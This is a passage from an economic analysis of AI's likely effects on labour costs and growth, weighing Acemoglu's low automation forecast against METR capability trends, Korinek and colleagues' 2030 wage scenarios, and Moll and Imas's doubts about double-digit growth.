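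Giving AI two more steps has made the saving seven times as large. A firm might even give AI a step that a person does slightly better, to avoid two hand-overs. Acemoglu's formula multiplies the number of tasks by an average saving, so it cannot represent this jump. It will tend to overstate savings while the tasks AI can do are scattered, and understate them once those tasks join up.

In many jobs, the steps between those AI can do involve other people. Varun (2026) describes his work as a data scientist in *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?* AI can quickly find out why two database queries give different results, but this may be only one part of moving a dashboard to a new system. He also has to meet the engineers, get a colleague to review his work and perhaps ask another team to add a missing measure.

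According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Alex Imas and co-authors think the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. If they are right, modest savings so far are a poor guide to what will happen once AI can do both.

### AI can now do much longer tasks

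METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model can complete by itself half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that METR's original data showed it doubling every four months. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are becoming harder to measure. One of the two experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate of labour-cost savings tested writing tasks that took people less than half an hour.

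An AI that succeeds only half the time can still save a firm money. Suppose a 20-hour task costs a firm $1,200 at $60 an hour. If the AI costs $50 per task, someone spends three hours checking each result, and a person redoes half of the tasks from scratch, the average cost is $830, a saving of 31%. If checking took a little over nine hours, the firm would save nothing.

Progress in AI is most useful where people can quickly check the work, and AI has also improved fastest on these tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A firm that gives AI this kind of work may have to pay someone to think through the whole problem again.

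Greater AI capability is a good reason to raise the inputs in Acemoglu's formula, but it makes the formula wrong only if AI's savings become so large that the remaining tasks limit further gains.

### Wage bills in three scenarios for 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, unlike in Acemoglu's forecast, AI creates new tasks, wages adjust slowly, and people who lose their jobs need time to find others. The scenarios assume that AI affects only the tasks of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62% of employment.

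| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over completely | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Total wage bill, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wage bill for managers, professionals, sales and office staff | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31% |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
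| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The total wage bill does not fall in any of the three scenarios. But output grows faster than wages, so firms' labour cost per dollar of output falls by 1%, 6.5% or 25%.

Some firms would save far more than this, while others would pay more for labour than now. In the extreme scenario, an insurance company would need many fewer staff and pay them less than it would have without AI. AI would do none of a building firm's on-site work, and the firm would pay wages a third higher than without AI because labour would be comparatively scarce in the jobs that AI does not affect. A calculation for a single firm that takes wages as given would leave out this effect.

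The total wage bill can fall under other assumptions. Korinek and colleagues keep AI's abilities and adoption as in the substantial scenario, but assume that AI automates more tasks and creates no new ones, that displaced workers struggle to find jobs, and that the supply of capital responds little to higher returns. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3% of GDP, or about 7% of the wage bill. Since AI has the same abilities in both cases, whether the wage bill rises or falls depends on what firms and workers do with it.

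Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore settle only part of the dispute. Peter McCrory, one of Korinek's co-authors, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

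None of the scenarios allows for weak demand, although people who lose their jobs usually spend less. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and reduce consumption's share. AI companies might then earn too little from consumers to justify further innovation. A firm can lower its labour cost by automating, but if all firms do so, each may have fewer customers.

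### Could growth exceed 10% a year?

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than even the extreme scenario. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but they consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable figure. This is still very fast, since an economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, though at 16.6% a year it would grow tenfold in that time.

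They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheaper. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain, and automated research has to make technology advance explosively.

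The condition about spending follows from tasks being complements. In the earlier example, a 90% fall in the cost of half the tasks reduced their share of spending from 50% to 24%. Most spending then goes to whatever AI has not made cheaper, such as scarce materials or services people want from another person, so the faster AI improves, the less each further improvement adds to growth.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds, by contrast, that growth in its model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year with a similar share of tasks automated, and the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Models can therefore produce very fast growth even when tasks are complements, if firms can build capital quickly enough to replace scarce labour. Moll and Imas accept this in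 theory but doubt that firms will automate and invest so quickly in practice.

They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year up to 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario is close to that limit in 2030. Their own figure of 4% to 5% is closer to the substantial scenario, where growth reaches 5.4% and the labour cost of a dollar of output falls by 6.5%.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

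Acemoglu still expects AI to replace little work. In his July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. The 4.6% in his original forecast also included tasks where AI only helps a worker, so the new forecast allows for somewhat more automation.

Acemoglu (2024) made a ten-year forecast because, he argued, most economic effects in that period must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. The argument is sensible, but AI has improved much more than his inputs allowed for. His essay puts more weight on how long firms take to use what AI can do. It gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers gained little from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices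 and incompatible software.

The example shows that accuracy alone does not create savings. AI may not meet the same obstacles, since 18% of American firms, which have 32% of all employees, already used it in late 2025. Acemoglu writes that several studies found no clear rise in productivity at firms that adopted AI, but Aldasoro and colleagues found a 4% rise among European firms.

Acemoglu expects AI to replace little work, but he warns that the industry is too focused on automation and could increase unemployment and inequality. These views are consistent if much of the automation is so-so, because displaced workers would then lose income without much gain to anyone else. He wants developers to build tools that help people instead, such as software that predicts which parts of a lesson pupils will find difficult. He makes the same case for "pro-worker AI" in *Automation Led to Economic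 Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints a Twitter discussion between Acemoglu and Joshua Gans, in which Acemoglu asks whether the problem with AI is "superintelligence or distorted intelligence". He thinks it is distorted intelligence. He argues that people mistake the pursuit of goals for intelligence, although plants and insects also pursue goals, and that real intelligence is general and suited to its surroundings. If he is right, firms will need people to notice when AI's abilities do not fit the situation, which would limit how much firms save on labour. But processing invoices does not require general intelligence, so this argument is stronger for whole jobs than for single tasks.

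*Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* ("Not everyone likes what the 'world's most influential economist' thinks about AI"; Knuchel, 2026) reports that *The Economist* harshly criticised Acemoglu, and suggests that his opinions on AI and liberalism provoked the criticism.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios help test his forecast that AI will take over at most 5% of tasks in ten years. By 2030, AI takes over 2% of people's tasks in the modest scenario, which is within that limit, and 9% in the substantial one, which exceeds it. Their starting point for mid-2026 implies that people used AI for only about 1.4% of their work, including work where it just helped. That share would have to double about every fourteen months to reach the substantial scenario by 2030.
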